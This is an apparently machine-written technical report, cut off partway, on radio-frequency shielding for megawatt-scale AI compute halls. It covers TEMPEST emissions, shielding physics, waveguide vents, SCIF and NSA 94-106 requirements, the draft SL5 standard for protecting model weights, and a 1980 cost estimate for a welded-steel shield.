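# Radio-frequency shielding for megawatt-scale compute halls: engineering and cost

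## How a radio-frequency shield works, and the hall used as an example

A radio-frequency shield is a closed metal envelope around a room or building. Radio waves lose nearly all their strength crossing it in either direction. Some shields protect delicate electronics from outside interference, and others keep signals from getting out. Governments, for example, put computers that handle secrets inside metal rooms so that nobody outside can pick up the computers' emissions.

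A newer idea is to put such a shield around an AI compute hall, a room that draws megawatts of power and houses the accelerator chips that train and run large models. Nobody has publicly reported a hyperscale AI hall (one on the scale of the largest cloud operators) inside a shield of the grade that governments use to protect secrets. Estimates of what one would require therefore have to come from older shielded buildings, written specifications and calculation.

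### Why an AI hall might need one

Every wire that carries a changing current is also a weak antenna. In a computer the currents change with the data, so the field around the machine contains traces of the computation. Engineers at Bell Labs noticed this during the Second World War, when a cipher teletypewriter under test made a distant oscilloscope react, and one of them found he could read the plain text of the message from the trace. Jaikaran and Benson (2026) describe the incident in *Background on TEMPEST*, a memorandum from the research service of the US Congress. They define TEMPEST as the US government's term for the study and control of signals that equipment leaks unintentionally. They say a well-placed antenna can pick up these signals from up to a mile away when interference is low.

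In an AI hall, an attacker would most want to steal the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Frontier weights represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, and a thief can easily use a copy, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) think the temptation to steal weights will grow as models become able to automate AI research. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of rules for AI labs that expect to be a top-priority target of the most capable states, calls for radio-frequency shielding around the rooms that hold such models.

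Laboratory attacks have demonstrated the leak on a small scale. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly above the chip of a small Nvidia computer board and recovered the parameters of a two-layer image-recognition network from its emissions. They also measured leakage from a desktop graphics card running a language model from 100 cm away through glass, but their attempt to recover the weights at that distance was only a proof of concept.

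Reading one chip among thousands from outside a building is much harder. Jaikaran and Benson point out that a data center provides some protection itself, because many machines running together mask one another. It is uncertain how far operators can rely on this masking. Graphics chips already run many operations in parallel, yet Horvath and colleagues did better than earlier attackers, who had modeled a single thread, by modeling the combined energy use of 32 threads that work in step. Ordinary hacking also works so well now that few spies need to use an antenna. A shield therefore makes most sense for an operator who has already closed the easier routes and still expects a patient, well-funded state to keep trying.

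### Decibels

Engineers rate a shield by its shielding effectiveness, which compares the field strength at a point without the shield, $E_1$, with the field strength at the same point once the shield is in place, $E_2$:

$$SE = 20 \log_{10}\frac{E_1}{E_2} \text{ decibels (dB)}$$

Every 20 dB cuts the field tenfold. Power goes with the square of the field, so it drops a hundredfold.

| Shielding effectiveness | Field strength left | Power left |
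|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 60 dB | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 100 dB | 1/100,000 | 1/10,000,000,000 |

Well away from a source in open air, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so 20 dB of shielding has the same effect as moving an eavesdropper ten times farther away. If a receiver could just pick up a signal one kilometer from an unshielded machine, 60 dB of shielding would reduce that range to about a meter. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a US Navy design handbook from the Naval Facilities Engineering Command, gives 100 dB at frequencies up to 10 GHz as the usual target for TEMPEST rooms.

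### What a millimeter of steel does

A metal wall weakens a radio wave in two ways. It reflects most of the wave, and the rest drives currents in the metal, which turn the wave's energy into heat as it travels through the metal.

A steel sheet reflects radio waves because its wave impedance, the ratio of a wave's electric field to its magnetic field, is much lower than that of air. The impedance is 377 ohms in open air and about 0.03 ohms in carbon steel at 1 MHz. With these values, the standard formula for reflection at the two faces of a sheet, $20 \log_{10}(377/4Z)$, where $Z$ is the impedance of the metal, gives about 70 dB.

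Absorption depends on the skin depth, the distance into the metal at which the field has dropped to 37% of its value at the surface:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi f \mu \sigma}}$$

Here $f$ is the frequency, $\mu$ is the permeability (how strongly the metal magnetizes) and $\sigma$ is the conductivity. Each skin depth of metal weakens the wave by 8.7 dB.

*MIL-HDBK-419A*, a US military handbook on grounding, bonding and shielding, lists carbon steel's conductivity as a tenth of copper's and iron's relative permeability at 1 MHz as 700. With those values, carbon steel has a skin depth of 0.0079 mm at 1 MHz. A one-millimeter sheet is therefore 127 skin depths thick and absorbs about 1,100 dB, a field-strength ratio of 10^55. In practice, this means only that nothing measurable gets through.

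Permeability is the least certain value in the calculation because it varies with the alloy and falls as frequency rises. If the steel did not magnetize at all, absorption at 1 MHz would fall to 42 dB and reflection would rise to 98 dB. The total of 140 dB would still be well above the Navy's target. At 10 GHz, the same unmagnetized sheet would absorb about 4,200 dB.

Wall thickness hardly matters at radio frequencies. Naval Facilities Engineering Command has found in practice that two layers of 26-gauge galvanized steel, each about half a millimeter thick, generally suffice for a TEMPEST room. Real rooms fall short of their theoretical figures because of openings, joints and penetrations in the metal. The Navy's engineers rank doors as the biggest problem, followed by bolted or gasketed seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and then ducts, vents and drains.

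Radio waves can pass through a shielded wall or through a leak in it, and the path that blocks less determines how well the room is shielded. If a wall that attenuates the field by 140 dB has a seam that attenuates it by 60 dB, one ten-millionth of the field gets through the steel and one thousandth gets through the seam. The room therefore provides 60 dB of shielding, and doubling the thickness of the steel would not improve it.

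Very small flaws can make a shield leak. A radio wave striking the wall drives currents in it, and a current that meets a slit has to flow around the ends. This detour creates a voltage across the slit, which makes the slit radiate like an antenna. The leakage depends heavily on the slit's length and hardly at all on its width. By the rules of thumb in *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a slit a quarter of a wavelength long radiates very efficiently, and one only a few hundredths of a millimeter wide can leak badly once its length reaches a hundredth of a wavelength. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 30 mm, so a 7.5 mm hairline crack in a weld can be an efficient antenna.

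Thin metal sheets block low-frequency magnetic fields less effectively. Close to a coil or a heavy power cable, the field is mostly magnetic and has a low impedance, so metal reflects little of it. A thin steel sheet also absorbs little at 60 Hz, where steel's skin depth is about 0.85 mm. *MIL-HDBK-419A* calculates that a quarter-millimeter iron sheet 30 cm from the source provides 3 dB of shielding at 60 Hz, 15 dB at 1 kHz, 52 dB at 10 kHz and 179 dB at 150 kHz. Reaching 99 dB at 60 Hz takes iron 7.6 mm thick. The National Security Agency (NSA) specification that the Navy used in 1988 therefore required only 20 dB of magnetic shielding at 1 kHz.

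An AI hall draws megawatts of mains power, and the current rises and falls with the chips' workload, as does the magnetic field around the supply cables. A signal limited to a few kilohertz can carry very little data, so this one would more likely reveal when a training run starts and stops than what the model's weights are. It is still the only kind of signal for which the thickness of the steel is worth calculating.

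### Holes that pass air and stop radio waves

A computer room can't be a completely sealed steel box, because air and cooling liquid have to get in and out. A long, narrow metal tube, called a waveguide below cutoff, can carry them through the shield without leaking radio waves.

The electric field along the surface of a good conductor must be close to zero, so a wave inside a metal tube has to fit between the walls. In a rectangular duct of width $a$, the simplest pattern that fits is half a wave across the width. Waves longer than $2a$ do not fit, so they cannot travel along the duct.

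The algebra is short. A wave of frequency $f$ has a wavenumber $k = 2\pi f/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Inside the tube this splits into a part across the tube, $k_c$, which the shape of the tube fixes, and a part along it, $\beta$:

$$k^2 = k_c^2 + \beta^2$$

When $k$ is larger than $k_c$, $\beta$ is real and the wave travels down the tube. When $k$ is smaller, $\beta^2$ is negative, so no wave travels and the field decays exponentially with distance from the mouth. The cutoff frequency is the frequency at which $k = k_c$.

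For a round tube of inner diameter $D$, the pattern that fits most easily has $k_c = 3.682/D$. (The number comes from a Bessel function, the curve that describes waves in a round space.) That puts the cutoff at

$$f_c = \frac{3.682\,c}{2\pi D} = \frac{175.7}{D} \text{ GHz, with } D \text{ in millimeters}$$

Below cutoff the field shrinks at the rate $k_c\sqrt{1-(f/f_c)^2}$ per unit of length. In decibels, over a tube of length $L$:

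$$SE = 32\,\frac{L}{D}\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{f}{f_c}\right)^2}$$

Well below cutoff, the square root is close to 1, and a tube provides 32 dB of attenuation for each diameter of length. A rectangular duct of width $a$ has $k_c = \pi/a$. Its cutoff frequency is 149.9 GHz divided by its width in millimeters, and it provides 27.3 dB of attenuation over a length equal to its width. Naval Facilities Engineering Command gives the same rules in inches and lets designers drop the square root when the frequency is under about a third of the cutoff, which introduces an error of at most 6%.

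As an example, take a round tube with a 6 mm bore that has to give 100 dB at 10 GHz. Its cutoff is 29.3 GHz, the square root comes to 0.94, and each diameter of length is worth 30 dB. A tube 20 mm long does the job. Wider tubes do worse than simple scaling would suggest, because their cutoff drops toward the frequency they have to stop:

| Bore | Cutoff frequency | Loss per diameter at 10 GHz | Length for 100 dB at 10 GHz |
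|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 29.3 GHz | 30 dB | 20 mm |
| 12.7 mm | 13.8 GHz | 22 dB | 57 mm |
| 15 mm | 11.7 GHz | 17 dB | 90 mm |
| 17 mm | 10.3 GHz | 8 dB | 210 mm |
| 18 mm | 9.8 GHz | none | no length is enough |

The tube becomes useless as its bore increases from 15 to 18 mm. The Navy handbook's practical limit for the bore is half an inch, or 12.7 mm. Wider pipes may need an insert that divides them into narrower channels.

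The formula applies only to air-filled tubes that are at least three diameters long and have no metal running through them. Water in the tube lowers the cutoff frequency considerably. A wire inside the tube forms a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff, so glass fiber can pass through the tube but copper wire cannot.

Many tubes side by side also leak more than a single tube. Air vents are usually honeycomb panels with hundreds or thousands of small cells. *MIL-HDBK-419A* lists figures for a steel panel with cells an eighth of an inch across and half an inch deep. At four diameters deep, the cells should give 128 dB by the formula, but the listed values run from 45 to 57 dB between 0.1 MHz and 2.2 GHz. The number of cells accounts for part of the gap, and the way the panel joins its frame may account for more. The formula is best treated as an upper limit for a vent, and a buyer should ask for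 the measured figure for the whole panel.

### What shields against nuclear pulses can teach

Most large shielded buildings were built to protect electronics from high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), not to prevent eavesdropping. A nuclear weapon that explodes between 30 and 400 km above the ground produces this pulse, which can wreck electronics across a wide area. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG), an online reference for US government construction, describes its three phases. E1 lasts from nanoseconds to microseconds and strikes equipment both directly and through the lines that feed it. E2 can last up to seconds and resembles the effect of nearby lightning. E3 lasts from seconds to minutes and drives slow currents through long power lines. A welded steel shield, with filters and surge protection on the lines, protects against E1 and E2. The military standard, MIL-STD-188-125,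 requires the shield to provide at least 80 dB of attenuation.

Pulse-shielded buildings are good evidence about leakage from an AI hall because a steel wall blocks signals equally well in both directions. If the transmitter and receiver swap places, the strength of the signal between them stays the same. This property, called reciprocity, holds for any passive structure whose materials respond in proportion to the field. Naval Facilities Engineering Command treats the problems and solutions as basically the same whether a shield has to keep signals in or out. Lessons from pulse-shielded buildings about welding large steel boxes, hanging doors in them and what they cost should therefore apply to an AI hall too.

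The evidence is weaker on frequency. The pulse reaches from very low frequencies to a few hundred megahertz, whereas TEMPEST rooms have to shield up to 10 GHz. A building can therefore pass every pulse test and still leak at the frequencies where fast digital electronics radiate. For example, a round air duct 100 mm across and 300 mm long gives about 95 dB of attenuation at 300 MHz, which is ample for a pulse, but above its cutoff of 1.76 GHz it acts as an open hole. Seams also leak more as frequency rises, since the slit length that starts to matter shrinks from 10 mm at 300 MHz to 0.3 mm at 10 GHz.

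ETS-Lindgren, a maker of shielded rooms and cabinets, for example, sells one series of equipment enclosures as meeting both the military pulse standard and NSA 94-106, an NSA specification for high-performance shielding. For two other series in its catalog, the company mentions only the pulse standard.

Pulses and leaked computer signals also differ in strength. A pulse can be strong enough to saturate steel, which means the metal cannot magnetize any further and shields less well, so designers may need thicker plate. Leaked signals are far too weak to do this. The filters on the power lines must also survive the pulse's surge, which manufacturers prove by injecting a large current pulse. Surge arresters respond to a large voltage but not to a small one, so the reciprocity rule does not apply to them.

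Leakage through a filter depends on its insertion loss, which is how much of a faint signal it removes at each frequency. The standard test measures insertion loss with a 50-ohm impedance at each end of the filter, although real power wiring usually has a much lower impedance. A pulse rating does not replace this measurement, and a filter bought for an AI hall would need its own insertion-loss figures up to 10 GHz.

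TEMPEST rooms may also need to be electrically isolated. The shield then connects to the building's ground at a single point, and insulation separates it from the structure on all six sides. A price based on a pulse-shielded building may not include this work.

### The reference hall

The reference hall is hypothetical. It is small enough to calculate by hand, and its power density is similar to that of current AI installations. Its 75 liquid-cooled racks draw 10 MW in total, or about 133 kW each. The room is 30 m long, 20 m wide and 6 m high. The floor and ceiling are 600 m² each and the four walls total 600 m², so the shield has an area of 1,800 m².

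Its size would not have impressed the Navy's engineers in 1988, who were already dealing with shielded spaces of more than 1,858 m² of floor, three times as much. The power is what sets it apart. All 10 MW comes in as electricity and has to leave again as heat, 85% of it in liquid and 15% in air. The traffic across the shield consists of:

- **Power.** Cables bring in 10 MW. Each conductor would carry signals out along with it unless it passes through a power-line filter, a unit of coils and capacitors that lets mains current by and blocks higher frequencies.
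- **Liquid.** Pipes take away 8.5 MW of heat.
- **Air.** Ducts or vents take away the other 1.5 MW and supply fresh air for the staff.
- **Optical fiber.** All network traffic can travel on glass, which conducts no electricity and fits through a narrow tube.
- **Control wiring.** Temperature sensors, pump controls, fire alarms and door locks normally run on copper. Every such wire needs a filter or a conversion to fiber.
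- **People and equipment.** Staff come and go daily, and a rack has to fit through the opening when it arrives or fails. A door is the one part of the shield that no welder can close for good.

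## What SCIFs require and cost, and what the draft SL5 standard asks of AI facilities

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building that the US government has approved for work with its most sensitive intelligence. It is the natural model for an AI hall that has to withstand foreign intelligence services, and Thiergart and colleagues base the physical rules of their SL5 draft on it. (SL5 means security level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report.) But a SCIF does not have to block radio signals. Some builders use "shielded SCIF" to mean a room with a sheet of foil inside its walls, and others use it to mean a closed metal box, although the field that escapes from the foil room can be hundreds of times stronger than the field that escapes from the box.

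### A foil wall or a metal box

The rules for SCIFs come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), and builders follow the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) for the details. The manual's basic wall, Wall A, has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-absorbing fill between them to keep conversations from being overheard outside. Wall B adds steel mesh and Wall C adds half-inch plywood, for rooms where staff leave classified material out and nothing else in the building would slow an intruder.

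SCIFs do not include radio shielding by default. When it is added to Wall C, it is a layer of foil or foil-backed gypsum board between the plywood and the finished surface. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a 2021 guide for designers from In Compliance Magazine, describes the usual installation as foil between two layers of drywall, folded 6 to 8 inches (15 to 20 cm) onto the floor and ceiling. The rest of the floor and ceiling has no foil unless someone orders more.

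NSA 94-106 requires an enclosure with metal on all six sides. The doors are shielded, electrical lines pass through filters, and pipes, ducts and fibers enter through openings built to stop radio waves. Many of these enclosures are modular.

| | ICD 705 foil wall | NSA 94-106 enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Foil between layers of drywall, or between plywood and drywall | Closed metal shield, often modular |
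| Sides covered | Walls, with 15–20 cm returns at floor and ceiling | All six |
| Doors | No shielded doors required | Shielded doors |
| Wiring | No filters required | Filters on power, lighting and building controls |
| Pipes, ducts and fiber | Mostly untreated | Treated at the shield |
| Attenuation required | No figure | Up to 100 dB |
| Frequency range | No figure | 1 kHz to 10 GHz |

The manufacturer of the usual foil reports more than 100 dB of shielding between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz, and less at higher frequencies. That result comes from a small sample mounted on a steel test enclosure under ideal conditions, so it does not establish how well a wall made from the foil will perform.

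Most of the loss comes from how builders install the foil. If the reference hall had foil walls with 20 cm returns, about 1,160 of its 1,800 m² of surface would have no foil. Builders often connect the foil to a metal roof deck where there is one, but the deck has holes. Each screw that holds up the drywall also punctures the foil behind it. At one screw per square foot, the hall's four walls would have about 6,500 punctures, even with thicker copper.

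*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) gives measurements from two facilities. One followed NSA 94-106 strictly. The other used Wall A with foil and added most of what the ICD 705 details leave out: shielding on the floor and ceiling, shielded doors, filters, and waveguides for ducts and plumbing. The foil facility still provided less shielding, by 55 dB or more on average and by up to 80 dB. A 55 dB gap means the field outside is more than 500 times stronger, and an 80 dB gap means it is 10,000 times stronger.

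The comparison covers only two buildings and is not quite fair. The foil facility had windows, and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB, so the builders had little reason to seal every leak. But the engineers measured it before the last layer of drywall went on, and the screws for that layer probably weakened the shielding. The size of the gap between the two buildings is uncertain, but better foil seems unlikely to close it.

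A SCIF door has to block sound and carry a high-security lock, and both requirements are hard to combine with radio shielding. In Compliance Magazine reports that no door on the market combines the usual sound rating with the radio performance of NSA 94-106. Fitting the lock into a 100 dB door usually means taking the lock apart and modifying it, which voids its security rating. Designers therefore use two doors, one for sound and locks and another for radio waves, in a deep frame or at either end of a small vestibule. This arrangement is expensive to add after the walls are up.

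The ICD 705 manual includes a steel-lined vault that resembles a proper radio-frequency shield, though it is designed to prevent break-ins. Its lining is quarter-inch steel plate, welded continuously to steel members. The lining also covers the floor and ceiling if the concrete there is less than six inches thick. The vault door and every pipe and cable would still leak radio waves.

### Who decides

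The accrediting official, acting for the intelligence agency responsible for the room, approves the design and accredits the finished SCIF. A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), the government's specialist in leaked signals, reviews the plans and advises on countermeasures. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's manual, the CTTA directs the installation of radio protection when a room contains electronic processing and signals would still be too strong at the edge of its inspectable space, the area around the room that the occupant controls well enough to find an eavesdropper.

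Distance can therefore replace some of the shielding. In open air, the field 100 m from the equipment is 40 dB weaker than the field 1 m away. A hall in the middle of a large fenced site could need much less shielding than the same hall in a city office block. But a signal that leaves on a power cable or a water pipe can travel along it past the fence.

Some architects skip this assessment and copy a number into the specification. In Compliance Magazine describes projects whose specifications require 60 dB of attenuation from 1 to 10 GHz but whose drawings show ICD 705 walls, which aren't designed to reach any particular attenuation. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to build prefabricated rooms to SCIF standards may be inaccurate, and leaves it to the accrediting official to check. An AI company that buys a "SCIF-grade" data hall should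 ask for the attenuation at each frequency and the standard behind it.

### Has the government tightened the rules?

Several companies have described a major revision of ICD 705 in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's client alert, calls it the largest change in 15 years and says it requires shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, so that many existing SCIFs would need complete rebuilding. Davis Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements*, a builder's information sheet, gives the minimum shielding as 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz.

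The official documents contain no such change. The directive dates from May 2010, and the technical amendment in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), covers the creation of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and its director's duties. Version 1.5.1 of the construction manual, from July 2021, added only a chapter on officers from close allies working in American SCIFs. Davis Construction also calls the changes "upcoming" in the same sheet that presents the 40 dB figure as a requirement.

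The best explanation is that officials told contractors to plan for a revision they had not yet issued. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a note by a property adviser, supports this. It reports that on May 4, 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew its demand for compliance plans, which many contractors had built around a 2028 deadline. Version 1.5.1 remained in force, but the center said that a revised version was coming and that existing SCIFs would not be exempt. For now, 40 dB is a plausible forecast rather than an established rule.

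Even 40 dB would be a large improvement for a foil room. If the NSA 94-106 facility in the magazine's comparison achieved 100 dB, the foil facility achieved about 45 dB on average and as little as 20 dB at its worst frequency, even though it already had shielded doors and filters. Davis Construction lists thin, 26-gauge steel sheet as an alternative to foil. The Navy's two-layer TEMPEST rooms use the same gauge, so the difference between a 40 dB room and a 100 dB room would come mostly from the joints.

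### What a SCIF costs

Congress does not appear to have had a reliable total for what the government would have to spend to make every SCIF in the intelligence community comply with ICD 705. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed that the Director of National Intelligence estimate it, and that requirement remained in the law of December 2025, whose text the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) has published.

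A SCIF's price per square foot is of little use to an AI company unless it separates the fit-out from the shielding. The fit-out covers soundproof walls, locks, alarms, access control and construction-site security. The ICD 705 manual recommends building with US companies and US-citizen workers, and requires a security plan before the contract award. A SCIF can need all of this and still have no shielding. The shielding covers the metal, special doors, filters, treated openings and tests.

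The cost of the metal depends on the total area of the floor, walls and ceiling, so one room's price per square foot of floor is a poor estimate for a room with different proportions. An office 4 m square and 3 m high needs five square meters of shield for each square meter of floor, while the reference hall needs three. Applying the office's floor price to the hall would overstate the cost of the hall's steel by about two thirds.

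The error for power and cooling is in the opposite direction and far larger. The reference hall draws almost 17 kW per square meter of floor. If an ordinary office draws 50 W per square meter, the hall has more than 300 times as much power to filter and heat to remove for each square meter. A SCIF price per square foot could therefore be accurate for the walls but leave out most of the expensive equipment that passes through them.

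Retrofitting an existing building adds costs that are hard to predict. Stolley and colleagues think a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild because the work extends into the walls and structure. They also expect higher prices for materials and labor, and delays in getting vault doors, special seals and foil. The date of a quotation also matters. Cushman & Wakefield estimated in April 2026 that a year of new tariffs had raised material costs for US commercial construction by 6% and total project costs by 3%.

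### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues divide a secure AI site into Red Zones, where equipment can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone follows ICD 705 construction, with a continuous barrier on all sides and normally no windows. Radio shielding keeps signals from leaving, and all equipment inside must use wired connections. The zone also needs dedicated power conditioning, so that an outsider cannot learn about the computing from the power line. A filter that blocks only high frequencies would not be enough, because slow changes in the hall's power consumption would still pass through it.

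The Red Zones contain Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems with direct access to the most valuable models. The draft requires shielded racks for these systems, built to NSA 94-106. The racks sit inside the shielded Red Zone, but only the racks have a specified attenuation. For the Red Zone, the draft cites ICD 705, which specifies no attenuation, and TEMPEST/1-92, which covers laboratory tests for equipment. A contractor could not price the room's walls from these references. The draft would need to specify an attenuation in decibels and a frequency range, or assign someone to do the CTTA's job.

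The draft SL5 standard ties its emissions rule to a control in SP 800-53, the NIST catalog of security measures. That control tells organizations to follow national emissions policy according to how the government has classified their information. This leaves a legal gap, because a private company's model weights may have no classification. The draft deals with this by putting "SL5-protected information" wherever ICD 705 refers to classified information, and by letting the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. It also raises the question of whether self-certification gives real assurance. A company under pressure to start a training run would be judging its own leaks, so it seems that it should at least accept an outside test of the shield.

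The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Self-accreditation might shorten this, but a company can't weld a floor under racks that are already running. If it wants the six-month option, it has to install the shield, or at least the floor and the openings, when it builds the hall.

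### Rack, room or building

Version 0.1 leaves open whether the racks need the full NSA 94-106 performance or something less, and whether the Weight Enclave's boundary should be at the rack, the room or the building. The choice of boundary affects almost every part of the design.

To illustrate the differences, suppose each of the reference hall's 75 racks is 0.6 m wide, 1.2 m deep and 2.2 m high, with front and back doors, two power feeds, two coolant pipes, two air vents and one bundle of fiber. The room has a staff entrance, an equipment entrance and an emergency exit. The draft requires vestibules at Red Zone entrances and exits, so each opening has two shielded doors. Suppose also that the building's shell measures 60 × 40 × 10 m and has seven such openings.

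| Boundary | Area of shield | Shielded doors | Length of door seal | Service penetrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 racks | 700 m² | 150 | 840 m | 525 |
| Room | 1,800 m² | 6 | 46 m | A few dozen |
| Building | 6,800 m² | 14 | 106 m | A few dozen |

Shielded racks need the least metal but have by far the most places to leak. Their door seals are 18 times as long as the room's. They also have more penetrations, though comparing the counts somewhat overstates the difference. The hall has the same heat to remove in every case, so a room's pipes and vents are fewer but larger, and designers have to divide them into narrow channels. A room's power feeds are larger too. Even so, an installer could make a bad joint at any of the racks' 525 penetrations.

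Network cabling is another reason to shield the whole room rather than each rack. If racks are shielded individually, every link between them crosses two shields. Copper links would need a filter at each crossing, so fiber would be the only practical choice. Inside a shielded room, racks can connect over copper or fiber, and only the links that leave the room cross the shield.

Maintenance may be the most important difference between shielding each rack and shielding the whole room. If technicians open each of 75 racks for an hour a month, one at a time, some rack is open for 75 of the month's 720 hours, or about a tenth of the time. The operator could shut each rack down before opening it, but during a large training run that might interrupt many other racks. In a shielded room, technicians can work on open racks while the room's shield stays closed. They enter and leave through a vestibule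 whose two doors never open at the same time, so the hall is never exposed.

Rack shields limit the damage from a fault, because a bad seal exposes one rack instead of 75. But they also make it harder for the racks' signals to mask one another. Suppose all the racks emit equally and have 100 dB of shielding, and one door seal deteriorates to 60 dB. That rack's signal outside is then 40 dB stronger than any neighbor's and about 21 dB stronger than the other 74 combined, so it would be easy to pick out. A leak in a room's wall, by contrast, lets out a mixture of all the racks' signals.

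A building-wide shield can enclose the transformers and much of the cooling plant, so power can enter at a higher voltage through fewer and thinner cables. It also simplifies another open question, how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share. But it needs almost four times as much metal as shielding only the room. It also encloses offices, loading areas and plumbing that have nothing to do with the weights. Each needs its own penetrations, and repairs to any of these could disturb the shield.

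Shielding individual racks makes sense when only a few of them handle weights. Ten shielded racks would need 94 m² of metal and 20 doors. The draft allows research experiments run by models to take place outside the Weight Enclave. Training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and inference (running the finished model) must stay inside if they need direct access to the weights. In a hall built for training or inference, all 75 racks could easily need such access.

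The draft's combination of room and rack shielding allows a compromise, because the decibels of two separate shields roughly add up if the shields are not too close together and no cable or pipe carries signals past both. A 40 dB room and 60 dB racks would together provide close to 100 dB, and an open rack would still have the room's 40 dB. Whether this is cheaper than one very good room depends on the price of 150 rack doors that keep their 60 dB after years of use. The draft does not require dividing the shielding this way, but the option would have to be considered before the full NSA 94-106 figure was required for every rack.

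The room is the better boundary for the reference hall because all its racks handle weights. A single 1,800 m² envelope needs a manageable number of doors, and staff can work inside without opening it. The engineering is difficult because the full 10 MW of power and heat must pass through one shield.

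## A welded-steel command building priced in 1980

The reference hall needs one large, tight steel room, and US military planners commissioned a cost estimate for something similar in 1979. IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), written for the Defense Nuclear Agency, estimates the cost of enclosing a whole command, control and communications building in steel to protect it from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The building was hypothetical, but the estimates are detailed down to the hours each trade would work.

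The building is a one-story, windowless block of reinforced concrete, 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high (18 × 61 × 6 m). It houses radio transmitters, receivers and a computer room, and up to 100 people work there around the clock. Its floor covers 1,115 m², nearly twice the area of the reference hall's, and its floor, roof and walls total about 3,200 m². The building draws 400 kW, including lights and air conditioning, or 4% of the reference hall's power.

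### Why 30 dB costs as much as 100 dB

The agency wanted prices for shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB, at frequencies from 10 kHz to 100 MHz. The engineers planned to use 22-gauge steel (roughly 0.8 mm) for the 30 dB shield, 18-gauge (roughly 1.2 mm) for the 60 dB shield and 14-gauge (roughly 1.9 mm) for the 100 dB shield. They then learned that welders cannot join the two thinner gauges on a building site. Welders can join 14-gauge with special equipment, but they burn through some of it and cannot easily make the seam continuous. For one of the designs, using 14-gauge instead of 11-gauge (3 mm) would have saved about $20,000 in steel but added about $90,000 in labor. IIT Research Institute therefore chose 11-gauge for every welded shield.

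A 3 mm steel sheet is more than thick enough for 100 dB of shielding. The skin depth of the steel at 10 kHz is 0.13 mm, so the sheet is 23 skin depths thick and absorbs about 200 dB. The engineers needed only 120 dB, which included the required 100 dB and another 20 dB because fields are stronger near the corners of a metal box. They ignored reflection because a current that arrives along a cable and spreads over the shield is already in the metal.

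The engineers therefore used one design for all three grades. The only saving they found at 30 dB was to replace the shielded cable-entry room with a few steel boxes, and they thought that saving too small to price. An AI company that relaxed its requirement from 100 dB to 60 dB would likewise save nothing on welded sheet, though it might save on doors, filters and the repair of leaky seams.

This shield was designed to block pulses, so some of its openings are too wide for an AI hall. The largest air intake has honeycomb cells two inches square, which would let through signals above about 3 GHz.

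### Four welded shields

L. B. Knight & Associates, a Chicago firm of architects and engineers, devised the construction method for the welded shields. Workers would first fix flat steel bars to the concrete where the sheets would meet. They would then put up 5 × 10 foot sheets, leaving gaps of up to 10 mm between them, and fill the gaps with weld. They would also weld each sheet to the bars behind it through holes punched in the middle of the sheet. The building is forty sheets long, and the designers included no expansion joint because they expected the many joints between sheets to share the movement as the steel warmed and cooled.

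The long cables and pipes enter one end of the building through a quarter-inch steel plate, and welders join each metal pipe or conduit to the plate all the way around. The entry vault behind the plate is a shielded room for filters and surge arresters.

In a new building with an external shield, steel covers the outside of the walls and roof, but the floor sheet has to lie on top of the concrete slab. A steel plate on top of the foundation, under the walls, connects the two. The walls' reinforcing bars pass through this plate, and each bar must be welded to both faces of it. Because the steel is exposed to the weather, cold makes the welding harder, sunshine makes the building harder to cool, and the outside needs maintenance for the life of the building.

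**Internal shield, new building.** The steel lines the inside of the concrete, where the weather cannot reach it. It has to wrap around seven columns and the ceiling beams, which takes more sheet and more bending in the workshop. The ceiling, lights and ducts hang from rods welded to the steel, so no bolt goes through it. IIT Research Institute considered this design better for many sites. However, gypsum board covers the walls and tiles cover the floor, so a seam that starts to leak later is hard to reach.

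In one type of retrofit, workers strip the existing building to its shell, install an internal shield and put up new partitions. They shoot steel studs into the concrete to hold the bars. If the outer walls are concrete block, workers have to drill holes and use bolts instead, which adds $60,000.

If a retrofit keeps the interior walls, the shield has to cover both faces of every partition, because a floor sheet can't pass through a standing wall. This takes more steel and far more welding in cramped rooms. It also makes the shield hard to test. The space between a partition's two steel faces is closed, so an engineer can't put an antenna on each side of the shield. A test current sent across such an irregular shape might also miss some seams.

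### Pins and sprayed zinc

The high cost of welding led IIT Research Institute to sketch a cheaper shield near the end of the project. The design is similar to the internal shield for a new building but uses galvanized sheets that overlap by four inches. A worker with an explosive-powered tool drives a pin through the overlap into the concrete every three inches, about 85,000 pins in all. Pins alone do not guarantee good electrical contact, because the sheet can bow between them and dirt can lie in the joint, so a crew cleans the seams with grit and sprays them with a strip of molten zinc three inches wide and about 0.8 mm thick. The seams total 21,042 feet (6.4 km).

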